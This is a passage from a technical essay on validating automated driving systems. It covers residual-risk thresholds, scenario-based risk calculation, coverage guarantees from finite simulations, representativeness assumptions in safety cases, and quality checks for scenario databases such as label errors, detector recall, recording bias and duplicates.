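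"Acceptable" also needs a threshold. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes the release condition in ISO 21448: the developer must show that the residual risk is below the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the developer must also show that the residual risk from *unknown* hazardous scenarios meets the criteria. The standard sets no figure for this. Birkemeyer and colleagues note that it instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk. A developer who stops at premise 3 has therefore not met the standard, even if its database is good.

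### From passed tests to a risk figure

Test records support premise 1 directly, but a pass rate does not measure risk. Suppose a vehicle passes 9,990 of 10,000 cut-in tests. The ten failures matter far more if they involve gaps and speeds that occur every day than if they involve combinations that occur once in a decade. Neurohr and colleagues say that a simple success ratio can be adequate for comfort functions but might be a poor choice for safety goals.

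Scenario-based risk quantification weights the results by how often each situation occurs. Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (2023), describe the procedure used with TNO's StreetWise database. For each scenario category within the ODD, the analyst estimates from the database how often the vehicle will meet it, which is the exposure. Simulations then show how often the vehicle crashes and how badly it injures people. The total is

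risk ≤ Σ (exposure × expected harm),

with equality if the categories do not overlap. One of their data sets contains 6,316 cut-ins in more than 110,000 km of European motorway driving, or about one every 17 km. At 100 km/h, a vehicle would meet roughly six per hour. If simulations gave one serious crash per 100 million cut-ins, this category would contribute about 6 × 10⁻⁸ serious crashes per hour.

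The same weighting applies within a category. In *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing* (2018), a set of slides, Hardi Hungar of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) calculates the risk of a cut-in as an integral over the gap and the speed difference:

R = ∫ f(x) · h(x) dx,

where f is the frequency of a combination x and h the expected harm. In Hungar's illustration, which assumes constant severity, the risk peaks when the ego vehicle is closing at about 4 m/s on a car 9 m ahead. The most dangerous combinations contribute less because they are rarer.

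A poorly designed system can turn an ordinary situation into a critical one, so Op den Camp and colleagues call it a common misconception that developers need to simulate only the situations that look critical in the recordings.

The main objection to premise 1 is that the simulator may not be valid. Neurohr and colleagues point out that its validity depends on separate models of the environment, the sensors and other road users, and on how these models interact. The usual reply is to repeat some of the simulations on a test track and compare the results. This is good evidence for the cases repeated, but the simulator is most likely to be wrong in violent or unusual cases, which are the hardest to reproduce on a test track.

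An incomplete catalogue of categories also lowers the calculated risk, because a category that nobody has listed adds nothing to the sum. Op den Camp and colleagues therefore require the categories to cover the complete ODD.

### How finitely many simulations can be enough

Premise 2 covers the infinitely many concrete scenarios in each logical scenario, but only finitely many can be tested. Hungar (2020), in *A Concept of Scenario Space Exploration with Criticality Coverage Guarantees*, proposes a criterion for when a finite selection of simulations is enough. The criterion requires assumptions about the system's inner workings and about how to express the safety of a traffic situation mathematically. A simulation procedure explores the range of parameters and stops when the tests meet the criterion. If some additional conditions also hold, these tests are enough to assert that the system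 is safe throughout the logical scenario.

A much simplified example with invented numbers shows how assumptions like these can turn a finite set of tests into a guarantee. In the cut-in, the gap varies from 5 to 60 m and the speed difference from 5 to 40 km/h, while everything else is fixed. The measure of safety is the smallest distance between the two cars during the manoeuvre. Suppose the developer knows that this distance changes by at most 1 m for each 1 m change in the gap, and by at most 0.5 m for each 1 km/h change in the speed difference.

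The developer divides the range into cells of 2 m by 2 km/h and simulates the centre of each, which takes 28 × 18 = 504 runs. No point in a cell is more than 1 m and 1 km/h from the centre. If every run leaves at least 2 m between the cars, the distance anywhere in the range is at least

2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 m,

so the cars never touch, even for the infinitely many combinations that nobody simulated. If one run leaves only 1 m, the developer can divide its cell into four and simulate each part. The allowance for untested points then falls from 1.5 m to 0.75 m. The exploration can stop once the distance in every cell exceeds its allowance.

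The guarantee depends on the two limits, 1 m and 0.5 m, which have to come from knowledge of how the system works because the 504 runs cannot establish them. Suppose the vehicle brakes hard for gaps below 10 m and gently for longer ones. The smallest distance may then jump at 10 m, and neither limit holds across the jump. A developer who knows about the switch can analyse the two sides separately, but with machine-learned perception, such jumps may occur in places nobody knows about. Neurohr and colleagues add that the critical combinations may form several separate regions, and that a search algorithm may miss one.

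One alternative is to make a statistical claim. *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling* (2021) derives how the number of sampled runs affects the result and the confidence in it. The method assumes that the tester can restart a run from any initial state, which is possible in a simulator but not on a road. Sampling does not need the two limits from the example, but it gives a weaker result. By the failure-free formula, 3,000 random runs without a crash show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 would crash, but a small dangerous region could still remain.

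Another reply is to state where the tests prove nothing. Tu, Suo and colleagues, in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, call for dividing the parameter space into safe, unsafe and unknown regions. They criticise methods that cut each parameter's range into bins, as in the example above, because these scale poorly. With 20 bins for each of ten parameters, a developer would need about 10 trillion runs.

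A developer can then report what share of the space's volume it has verified, a version of the coverage ratio that Zhao and colleagues propose. But this share is a poor measure of how much risk has been covered. In Hungar's cut-in illustration, the risk is concentrated around one combination of gap and speed, so a developer could verify 99% of the volume and still leave out much of the risk.

Even perfect knowledge of a logical scenario is not enough to establish premise 2. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that an analyst may find every critical case in the logical scenario and still miss some that belong to the functional scenario behind it. For example, if the logical scenario for a cut-in has no parameter for a trailer, no number of runs will reveal that the automated vehicle overlooks a trailer behind the car cutting in.

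Hungar's guarantee does not cover the validity of the simulation, so it also depends on premise 1. In a later abstract, *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, Hungar wrote that the concept was still being elaborated, implemented and tested. For now, the criterion seems best treated as a statement of what a developer would have to know about a system. That knowledge may be feasible to obtain for a planner with a few documented modes.

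### Small omissions from the catalogue

Premise 3 is the easiest of the five to check, because the analyst can support it by going through the database. However, an omission that is small relative to the database may be large relative to the vehicle's remaining risk.

In the VVM project's check, 0.7% of the recorded accidents contained none of the phenomena in the catalogue. If an automated vehicle prevented 95% of the accidents that contained a catalogued phenomenon and none of the others, then out of every 1,000 accidents, about 50 of the first kind and all seven of the second would remain. The uncatalogued accidents would then make up about 12% of the remaining total, and their share would rise further if the vehicle prevented more of the catalogued ones.

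A developer does not have to test everything. Neurohr and colleagues ask for either evidence that the scenario classes are complete or a justification for each omitted class. For example, a developer can justify leaving roundabouts out of the tests for a motorway system. Rarity in the data is a weaker reason to omit a class, because it doesn't show how the vehicle would behave.

### The unrepresented share of driving

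A developer can defend premise 4 by showing that the recordings come from the kinds of road, weather and traffic in the ODD, and that the estimated unseen mass is small. Even so, a short time in unfamiliar situations can account for most of the risk. Let ε be the share of driving time that the vehicle spends in situations the database does not represent. If p_in is the probability of a failure per hour in represented situations and p_out the probability in the others, then

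p_road = (1 − ε) · p_in + ε · p_out.

Suppose that p_in is 10⁻⁷ and that the vehicle spends one hour in 10,000 in unrepresented situations, so that ε is 10⁻⁴. Because nobody has prepared it for them, it fails there once in every 100 hours, and p_out is 10⁻². Then

p_road ≈ 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴ · 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The unrepresented situations contribute ten times as much to the total as the represented ones. Further testing against the catalogue can reduce only the failures in represented situations, and eliminating all of those would lower the total by just 9%.

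This can change whether a vehicle is judged safe. If "failure" means a death and the vehicle averages 40 miles per hour, the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles corresponds to about 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The vehicle's failure rate is less than a quarter of that in represented situations but two and a half times that overall. To match the American rate, the vehicle would have to meet unrepresented situations in no more than about one hour in 30,000, or handle them much better.

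The database can help to estimate ε but not p_out. A developer could try to estimate p_out by removing a few categories from the catalogue before development and testing the finished vehicle on them. The estimate would probably be too low, because recorded categories are likely to be less strange than unrecorded ones. A developer can try to reduce p_out by making the vehicle slow down when it does not recognise its surroundings, which is in effect Koopman's advice to detect surprises and remain safe. This may be cheaper than reducing ε.

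### When the frequencies differ

The decomposition treats p_in as known, but the developer calculated it using the frequencies in the database. If the vehicle meets the dangerous situations more often than the recording cars did, the calculated p_in is too low. The general form of the calculation comes from work on nuclear protection systems. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016), Bishop and Povyakalo write a system's failure probability as the average of its failure probabilities in different situations, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

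Let π be a situation's share of the database, θ its share on the road and q the vehicle's failure probability in it. If no situation is more than k times as frequent on the road as in the data, then θ ≤ k · π for each one, and

p_road = Σ θ · q ≤ k · Σ π · q = k · p_database.

The vehicle reaches this bound only if all its failures occur in situations that are k times as frequent on the road. This happened in the earlier example, where aquaplaning was five times as common on the new roads and caused five times as many failures. The bound is usually cautious, but the developer can use it without knowing which situations make the vehicle fail.

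The bound has no finite k if a situation occurs on the road but never in the database, because π is then zero. The developer has to treat such situations separately, which gives

p_road ≤ k · p_database + ε · p_out.

Bishop and Povyakalo show how sensitive a test result can be to k. In their example, a system has passed 3,000 tests, only six of which belong to the rarest of five classes. If the test frequencies are correct, its failure probability is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, k is 51 and the bound rises to 0.051, about the same as 59 passed tests would give with correct frequencies. An exact calculation gives a bound of 0.040.

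The total difference between the database and road frequencies can be small even when the database underrepresents a situation by a large factor. If a situation makes up one in a million scenarios in the database and one in 10,000 on the road, it is 100 times as common on the road (k = 100), but the distance measure ½ Σ |π − θ| may be only 0.0001.

The remedy is to test rare classes more often than they occur. In the example, 300 extra tests for the rarest class increase the total by 10% and lower the worst case to about 0.0023, at which point another class sets the limit. With 300 extra tests for every class, the total increases by 50% and the original bound of 0.001 holds for any shift of up to ten percentage points. A developer who is unsure of the frequencies can therefore compensate with extra tests, provided that the class is in the catalogue.

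The comparison also has to cover differences within each category. Op den Camp and colleagues report 2,195 cut-ins in about 35,000 km of Dutch driving and 161 in 2,500 km of German driving. Both rates are about one every 16 km, so comparing only categories would give a k of about 1. But Dutch drivers most often cut in with a time gap of 0.65 seconds to the car behind, and German drivers with 0.85 seconds. A database recorded in Germany might therefore contain too few cut-ins with the shortest gaps for a vehicle sold in the Netherlands. Op den Camp and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is uncertain because there are so few German cut-ins, so k is uncertain too.

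*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the practice of either fully reusing or discarding evidence from conditions that only partly match the new ones. In its example, a vehicle has driven without failure in autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that conditions in spring and summer are no worse, partly because adverse scenarios make up 9% of traffic instead of 14%. The method finds the least favourable prior beliefs consistent with this judgement and a few others, and calculates the confidence that remains.

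With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the failure probability per scenario is at most 0.001. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as adding 120 summer ones would, and the benefit levels off as more winter scenarios are added. Using old data this way is more defensible than counting all of it, but the 90% figure is a judgement based on the two percentages, not calculated from them. A failure probability of 0.001 per scenario is also far too high for a safety claim about a road vehicle.

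### Driving outside the ODD

Premise 5 is false if taken literally, since the weather can change faster than a truck can reach a parking place. The developer needs the weaker premise that the vehicle seldom leaves its ODD and usually copes when it does. Op den Camp and colleagues therefore require the risk calculation to include situations in which the vehicle leaves its ODD unintentionally, which adds a third term. If the vehicle spends one hour in 100,000 outside its ODD and fails there once per 100 hours, the term adds 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, as much as all the represented situations together in the earlier example.

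The developer can add known kinds of exit from the ODD, such as sudden snowfall, to the catalogue and test the response. Monitoring in service can reveal some unknown kinds. A vehicle is most likely to miss an exit when the ODD description lacks the relevant attribute, as with diesel on the road. It is then unclear whether the situation is outside the ODD or in an unrepresented part of it. This does not affect the calculation as long as the developer counts the situation only once.

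### Writing a scoped claim into a safety case

A scoped claim states which data it holds for. In the Goal Structuring Notation, the database is a context element and its representativeness is an explicit assumption. In the following example, again with invented numbers, the top goal is that the vehicle causes fewer than 10⁻⁶ serious failures per hour where it is deployed.

| Element | Wording | Failures per hour |
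| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | ODD description, version 3; database D, version 7, with its recording dates, roads, sensors and labelling rules | – |
| Goal | At the frequencies in D, the vehicle causes at most 10⁻⁷ serious failures per hour | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Assumption 1 | No situation in D is more than three times as frequent on the road | 2 × 10⁻⁷ more |
| Assumption 2 | At most one hour in 100,000 brings a situation within the ODD that D does not represent, and the failure probability is then at most 10⁻² per hour | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
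| Assumption 3 | At most one hour in 100,000 takes place outside the ODD, with the same failure probability | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the limit. The goal that the tests support contributes only a fifth of this, and the assumptions contribute the rest. A reader can see which assumptions would have to be wrong, and by how much, for the top goal to fail. For example, if assumption 2 were wrong by a factor of ten, the total would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds the limit.

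Most safety cases are not as explicit as this. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) derive ten requirements for the structure of a safety argument from the literature and their own experience in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*. A *risk argument* shows how the developer has reduced the risk, and a *confidence argument* explains why a reader should trust the steps. A developer can attach the confidence argument to individual steps at marked places called assurance claim points, and the step from the database to the ODD is an obvious place for one.

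Two further parts are meant to help outside assessors. The *contextualization argument* explains terms, the system and its environment, and the *soundness argument* describes how the developer has dealt with uncertainty, for instance through independent reviews. Loba and colleagues list the ODD, the behaviour specification and the system description among the relevant context documents, but not the scenario database. A developer whose argument is based on recorded scenarios should add it, because the meaning of "every known scenario" depends on which recordings the analysts have searched.

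Their structure also offers a partial check on the assumptions. It separates scenario-based acceptance criteria from global ones, which apply to the vehicle's overall performance in its intended environment. A global result does not depend on the catalogue, so a failure rate on the road well above the calculated 5 × 10⁻⁷ would show that something in the table is wrong. But because these failures are so rare, the developer would need millions of hours of driving to find out.

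### Testing the assumption with a counter-hypothesis

A developer who has evidence for an assumption should turn the assumption into a goal. Glasmacher and colleagues provide a way to do this. At each step of their argument, they formulate the counter-hypothesis that the larger goal is false even though the smaller goals are true. The step holds if the evidence refutes this counter-hypothesis. If the evidence confirms it, either the strategy is inadequate or the scenario concept is incomplete.

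The counter-hypothesis to premise 3 is that the database contains a relevant situation outside the catalogue. The analyst can refute it by checking every recording, as Glasmacher and colleagues did for inD. The counter-hypothesis to premise 4 is that the ODD contains a relevant situation missing from the database. A single example confirms it, and in an open context it is almost certainly true, so the step fails.

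The developer can make the step defensible by putting a number into the counter-hypothesis: "More than one hour in 100,000 within the ODD brings a situation that D does not represent." By the failure-free formula, about 300,000 hours of fresh recordings without such a situation would refute this with 95% confidence, provided that the hours are independent and come from the roads in question. A hundred cars recording ten hours a day would need 300 days, which is expensive but feasible. The result would support the first half of assumption 2, but the second half, about how the vehicle performs in those situations, needs other evidence.

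Glasmacher and colleagues list several kinds of argument. Some rest on knowledge, such as expert surveys and the known limits of the system. Others rest on data, such as saturation curves and simulations that show how sensitive the results are to each parameter. In inD, they found clear saturation in the types of base scenario and in individual parameters, such as an object's initial speed. They add that whether this saturation is sufficient depends on the probabilities and confidence that the overall safety argument requires. A developer therefore has to draw up a table like the one above before deciding how much data to record.

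### Does scoping make a safety case more honest?

Scoping the completeness claim to a database lets an assessor check it. The assessor can search version 7 of database D for an accident that the catalogue does not explain, but cannot test the unqualified claim that the catalogue is complete. Loba and colleagues stress that developers should make their assumptions explicit, because every safety argument involves subjective choices. Scoping also reduces rework. If the vehicle moves to another country, the goal about D still holds and the developer has to revisit only the assumptions.

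Critics can reply that the hard part of the problem is now in an assumption that few readers will notice. In *Scenario-based V&V Process*, Möhlmann and Gerwinn (2019) state plainly that their template for scenario-based testing measures representativeness relative to the recording process, and that the final risk assessment is relative to the quality of the recorded data, but the second statement is in a comment near the end. The template's last step is to estimate the risk that the vehicle will violate its requirements "in the real world", and a manager who reads only that estimate will not see the qualification.

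Collecting evidence before structuring the argument can make this worse. In their 2026 paper, Loba and colleagues cite the concern that developers who work in this order will build the argument around whatever evidence they have. A company that has paid for a large database has a strong incentive to choose a claim that the database can support. Regulators do not limit their requirements to such claims. Under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping, an activated system must not cause any collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and a collision can be foreseeable even if nobody has recorded one like it.

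The critics are right that a safety case whose top goal is scoped to a database can succeed while the vehicle is dangerous. Their objection is much weaker if the top goal concerns the road and the scoped claim is one of several supporting it. The assumptions then have to be quantified, because "the database is representative" sounds harmless, whereas a figure such as "at most one hour in 100,000" lets an assessor ask how many hours the developer has recorded.

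## Quality checks for a scenario database

Recorded driving is good evidence only if the database describes it correctly. An assessor who reads "database D, version 7" in a safety case can't see that a sensor missed a motorcycle or that someone labelled an icy road as dry, and these errors carry through to every later calculation.

*scenario.center* (Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein, 2024) presents a scenario database with a public demonstration version and names four factors that determine its quality: the input data, the scenario concept, the processing that extracts scenarios from recordings, and the coverage of real traffic. How much each factor matters depends on the use. For example, an engineer needs a representative database to estimate how often cut-ins occur, but not to find a difficult cut-in to try in a simulator.

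The scenario concept must be unambiguous and complete enough to classify everything in the input data. Schuldes and colleagues can argue that it meets these requirements when they know the application, but not for the database as a whole, because applications need different levels of detail. Checking the data cannot reveal an attribute missing from the concept, so the following checks take the concept as given.

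### Errors in the recordings

The scenario.center database accepts only data in the OMEGA format, which sets minimum requirements for accuracy and for how a recording represents and classifies objects. Even random errors matter, because they do not cancel out among the most dangerous scenarios.

Suppose a sensor measures a third of all gaps correctly, a third 2 m too short and a third 2 m too long. An analyst wants to count the cut-ins with a gap below 10 m.

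| True gap | Number of cut-ins | Number measured as below 10 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6–8 m | 30 | 30 |
| 8–10 m | 90 | 60 |
| 10–12 m | 300 | 100 |
| Over 12 m | Several thousand | 0 |

The analyst counts 190 close cut-ins instead of 120. Of the 190, 100 were not close, and another 30 that were close are missing from the count. Gaps just above the limit are much more common than gaps just below it, so more cut-ins are wrongly counted as close than wrongly left out. Overcounting is the cautious error, but the analyst will then look for the hazards behind 100 cut-ins that were not close.

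Cleaning the data can remove real events. *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* (2023) describes a method that reconstructs trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to deal with errors and noise before it labels what each road user is doing. Any such repair relies on assumptions about normal movement, and if these are too strict, it may remove a genuine swerve as noise. If the database owner keeps the original data, an analyst can compare the two versions where the repair changed the most.

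Occlusion is harder to notice because it produces no strange values. If a lorry hides a motorcycle from the recording car, the data show an empty lane. The VVM project found that occlusion is common in accidents, so these omissions are not random.

The sensors also limit what the database can contain. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024), a report on TNO's StreetWise database, calls a 360-degree view optimal but does not strictly require it, because the most relevant road users are usually in front. A narrow forward-looking sensor can miss vehicles that cross from the side.

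A database therefore needs to store what each sensor could detect. Suppose a fleet has recorded 1,000 hours, only 400 of them with a rear sensor, and the software has found 80 cars that pulled in closely behind the ego vehicle. The rate is 80/400, or one every five hours. Dividing by all 1,000 hours gives one every 12.5 hours, which understates the rate because it assumes that no car pulled in behind during the 600 hours without a rear sensor.

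### Labels with a known error

Damm and Galbas ask for labels whose error is at least known. Even a fairly inaccurate label is usable if the analyst knows how inaccurate it is. Suppose 200 of 10,000 scenarios took place on ice. The labelling software misses 10% of these and wrongly reports ice in 1% of the other 9,800. It finds 180 + 98 = 278 icy scenarios, which is 39% too many. An analyst who knows both error rates can recover the true share:

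(0.0278 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.02.

An analyst who doesn't know them can't tell whether 278 is too high or too low. However, the correction applies only to the total and does not show which 98 scenarios are mislabeled.

Wrong labels do more damage when the analyst needs a yes-or-no answer. Suppose the database contains 200 crashes into trees, all of which involved aquaplaning, and each has a 1% chance of lacking the aquaplaning label. The chance that all 200 have the label is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In the other 87% of cases, the analyst will wrongly conclude that aquaplaning is not DB-necessary and start searching for another hazard. The analyst can prevent this by first checking the crashes without the label by hand, since there will be only about two of them.

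The opposite mistake, such as attributing a crash to aquaplaning when spilled diesel caused it, is easier to overlook. The analyst therefore also has to recheck a random sample of the accidents that appear to have an explanation.

### Missed and false detections

Software that extracts scenarios from recordings can report a cut-in that never happened or miss one that did. Its *precision* is the share of its detections that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of real scenarios that it detects. The real number of scenarios is

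detections × precision / recall.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the software that found 6,316 cut-ins in 110,000 km of European motorway driving had a precision of 95% and a recall of 80%. The real number would be 6,316 × 0.95/0.8, or about 7,500, which is one cut-in every 15 km instead of every 17 km. The older safety standard ISO 26262 sorts exposure into broad classes, and neighbouring classes differ by an order of magnitude, according to the 2025 review by de Gelder and colleagues. A 16% undercount would rarely change the class, but it would carry over in full to a numerical estimate of risk.

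The effect is larger if the software is worse at detecting the dangerous cut-ins, for example because they are quick and happen in dense traffic. The following numbers are invented, but they add up to the same totals.

| | Close cut-ins | Other cut-ins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real number | 150 | 7,350 |
| Correctly detected | 60 | 5,940 |
| Recall | 40% | 81% |
| Chance that the vehicle crashes in one | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

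The expected number of crashes over this distance is 0.000157, almost all of them in close cut-ins. Dividing both detected numbers by the overall recall of 80% gives 75 close cut-ins and 7,425 others, which corresponds to 0.000082 crashes, still only about half the true risk. To avoid this underestimate, the analyst needs to know the recall for close cut-ins separately.

Schuldes and colleagues published one check of their software, in which they examined by hand a random sample of 150 of the 59,253 base scenarios it had found in the inD data. They found no errors in classification or timing. By the failure-free formula, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the detections were wrong, which still allows for almost 1,200 wrong detections. The check measures precision but not recall, because it examined only scenarios the software had detected, not those it had missed.

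To measure recall, someone has to go through random stretches of the recordings and mark every cut-in. In the example, finding 300 cut-ins would take about 44 hours of recordings at 100 km/h and would measure recall to within about five percentage points. Finding 300 *close* cut-ins this way would take 220,000 km of recordings, twice as much as the database contains.

A second detector that works differently can help estimate recall for rare scenarios. If it finds 50 real close cut-ins and the first detector found 20 of them, the first detector's recall is about 40%. This estimate will be too high if both detectors miss the same events, for instance because a lorry blocked the view. Recall can also be measured on simulated traffic, where the analyst knows what every vehicle did. *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* evaluated its method on data from the CARLA simulator before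 applying it to real recordings. But if the simulated data are cleaner than the real data, the measured recall will probably be too high.

Schuldes and colleagues want algorithms tested on diverse input data and the quality checks repeated often, especially when the input data change. A detector tuned on drone recordings may perform much worse on data from a car's radar.

### Bias in what was recorded

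Accurate recordings can still be unrepresentative of real traffic. *The highD Dataset* (2018) lists requirements for recording traffic for safety validation. Road users should behave naturally and ideally not know they are being measured. The data should include every time of day and every environmental condition, and should come from more than one stretch of road. These requirements are hard to meet together. For example, a drone high above a motorway has little influence on drivers, but it can't fly in a storm.

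Traffic can differ even between nearby places. Schuldes and colleagues compared conflicts between crossing road users at the four intersections in inD. Fewer of the conflicts at the Frankenburg intersection had a short time to collision or a short time gap. The researchers attribute this to the speed limit, which is 30 km/h there and 50 km/h at the other three. Pooling the four intersections will hide the difference, and an analyst who records only streets like Frankenburg will underestimate how small the time margins in city traffic can be.

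If the analyst knows how the recording conditions differ from those on the road, weighting can correct for it. Suppose a hazard appeared 18 times in 9,000 km of summer driving and 10 times in 1,000 km of winter driving. The pooled rate is 2.8 per 1,000 km. A vehicle that drives equally far in both seasons will meet it

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

times per 1,000 km, more than twice as often. But the winter rate comes from only ten events, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 18 per 1,000 km. Weighting removes the bias without making up for the lack of winter data, and it can't help at all with a season in which nobody recorded anything.

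The driver and the recording vehicle also affect what is recorded. People who know they are being recorded may drive more carefully than usual, and other drivers may keep their distance from a car with conspicuous sensors. The ego vehicle's behaviour also affects which scenarios it encounters. A large gap ahead gives other cars room to cut in, so an automated vehicle that keeps a longer distance than the recording drivers did may encounter more cut-ins than the database predicts, even on the same roads.

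To correct for any of this, the analyst needs to know when and where each recording took place. StreetWise combines satellite positions with maps to add the road layout, and can look up the weather for that position and time in meteorological databases. The same information shows how often conditions crossed the boundary of the ODD during recording.

### Crashes missing from accident databases

Accident databases have a sampling bias toward serious crashes, because investigators can attend only the crashes they hear about, and they hear about serious ones more often. GIDAS also includes only accidents in which someone was hurt. Suppose a city has 1,000 rear-end crashes a year, of which 50 injure somebody, and 100 pedestrian collisions, of which 90 do. An injury database would contain 50 rear-end crashes and 90 pedestrian collisions, so pedestrian collisions would seem almost twice as common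 as rear-end crashes, although they are a tenth as common. If the injured drivers in half of those 50 rear-end crashes never report their sore necks, the database would contain only 25 rear-end crashes.

This is harmless if the developer only wants to know which crashes hurt people most often, but it causes problems if the developer uses the database to find hazards. A hazard may lead only to minor bumps because human drivers notice it late but still brake. An automated vehicle that doesn't notice it at all would hit it at full speed, and the developer would have found no accident involving that hazard in the database.

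Under-reporting has the opposite effect on the benchmark for human drivers. Damm and Galbas restrict their GIDAS benchmark to accidents above level 1 on a scale of injury severity. If humans fail to control a situation ten times in a million but the database contains only four of these failures, the automated vehicle has to match the four, which is a stricter requirement than intended. However, the comparison is fair only if both sides count the same kind of accident. If a company counts every scratch on its own vehicles, they will look worse than human drivers whose scratches were not reported.

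### Valid files and impossible traffic

Software can check that a file follows the widely used OpenSCENARIO format, but a valid file can still describe cars that drive through each other. The 2025 review suggests watching the scenario in a viewer such as esmini, which is practical for a few hundred scenarios but not for 100,000. At that scale, a program can search for overlapping vehicles and for accelerations beyond what tyres can deliver, leaving only the suspicious cases for a person to review.

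An accurately recorded scenario can still be an invalid test, because when a simulator replays recorded traffic exactly, the other cars do not react to the vehicle under test. If that vehicle brakes where the recorded driver did not, the car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. Scenario.center therefore offers a second kind of replay, in which a driver model takes over when such a conflict arises, but the developer then has to validate that model too.

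The simulator can add further errors. According to Schuldes and colleagues, many tools support only part of OpenSCENARIO and may interpret it differently, and the format lacks some triggers useful for sideways movements at urban intersections. When they used scenarios from their database to test an adaptive cruise control in CARLA, the times to collision were shorter than in the recordings. They suggest that the cruise control drives more aggressively than the recorded drivers, but an error in converting the scenarios could produce the same result. A developer can check for such an error by simulating the recorded driver's own trajectory, which should reproduce the original times to collision.

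### Origin, versions and duplicates

Traceability means that an analyst can follow each scenario back to its source and see every change made to it since. Most of the other checks depend on it, because a suspicious near-accident is of little use if nobody can find the recording. However, raw sensor data take up about 100 times as much space as lists of detected objects and need the sensor manufacturer's proprietary software to interpret, so StreetWise works with the lists instead. The database itself stores only parameters and fitted curves. If an analyst later suspects that the software missed something, they need the original data, which someone must have kept elsewhere.

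Analysts comparing two versions of a scenario database need to know which detector produced each, because a software update can look like a change in traffic. If a new detector raises the recall for cut-ins from 80% to 95%, the number of cut-ins in the database rises by 19% without any new recordings. Searches of the database also have to be repeatable. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes tools that SYNERGIES, a European project that builds on SUNRISE, is developing to record each search together with the data needed to reconstruct it.

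The same event can enter a database more than once. If two database owners have imported the same public data set, a search across both databases will return its scenarios twice. In drone recordings, every vehicle can serve as the ego vehicle, so a single lane change may produce a scenario for each car nearby. Duplicates make the statistics look stronger than they are. If 30,000 fresh scenarios consist of 10,000 events recorded three times each, the 95% limit on the unseen mass is 0.0003, not 0.0001. If every entry appears at least twice, the Good–Turing estimate falls to zero, as it did for the long roadworks.

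The 2025 review describes measures of dissimilarity that can find near-duplicate scenarios, for example by comparing parameters or whole trajectories, so that developers can skip redundant tests. Ordinary cut-ins resemble one another because they are common, so deleting near-duplicates from the database would distort the frequencies. When counting scenarios, the analyst should merge two entries only if their time and place show that they are the same event.

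Similarity can also mislead in testing. The review warns that comparing parameters ignores whether two scenarios are equally challenging. For example, gaps of 9 m and 11 m differ by 2 m, as do gaps of 49 m and 51 m, but if the vehicle brakes hard only below 10 m, the 9 m and 11 m gaps test different behaviour.

### Separate data for building and checking

A catalogue built from a database will fit that database well. To find out how well it fits other traffic, the analyst needs recordings that were not used to build it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that the test scenarios and the estimate of real traffic often come from the same limited data set, and plan to address this dependence in future work.

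Randomly splitting individual scenarios between building and checking the catalogue can hide gaps in it. Suppose a ladder falls onto the road in a drone recording and appears in the scenarios of five ego vehicles, and the analyst tosses a coin for each scenario. The check can reveal that the catalogue lacks ladders only if all five scenarios end up in the checking half, since otherwise the builders have already seen one. The probability that all five do is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If the analyst tosses a coin for each recording instead, the probability is 50%. Checking with recordings from another town is better still, because it also shows whether the catalogue depends on local roads.

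Recordings used to check the catalogue also stop being independent of it once the analyst extends the catalogue to include a misfit found in them. A second run on the same recordings will find fewer misfits, but the developer can't count that result as new evidence.

### Requirements of standards and operators

Among recent ISO documents, ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including the data used to develop it, and ISO 34505 covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them. Database operators differ widely in what they demand.

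Safety Pool, run by the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI, held more than 250,000 scenarios and had more than 500 organisations enrolled, according to James (2023) in *Safety Pool Scenario Database explained*. Contributors earn credits according to how unique and how valid their scenarios are, and exchange them for scenarios from the restricted part of the database. This is a sensible way to collect unusual tests, but contributors have little reason to submit another ordinary cut-in, so the resulting counts are not a reliable guide to how often anything happens on the road.

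In the same interview, Siddartha Khastgir of Warwick named ease of use, relevance to the ODD and diversity as the main criteria for choosing a database, and said the field still had to agree on quality requirements for each. Khastgir said the biggest challenge was ensuring that a database offers a representative set of complete scenarios for an ODD.

According to Safety Pool's documentation page *Scenarios* (2021), the database is meant to store functional and logical scenarios and leave the concrete ones to whoever runs the tests. Two developers can therefore test different gaps and speeds from the same entry. Each needs to record the values tested, because an assessor will not find them in the database.

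StreetWise requires its input to include each object's identity and type, and its position, speed and heading over time. De Gelder and colleagues point out that turning a recorded scenario into a test involves assumptions, and they recommend evaluating these, for instance in an audit.

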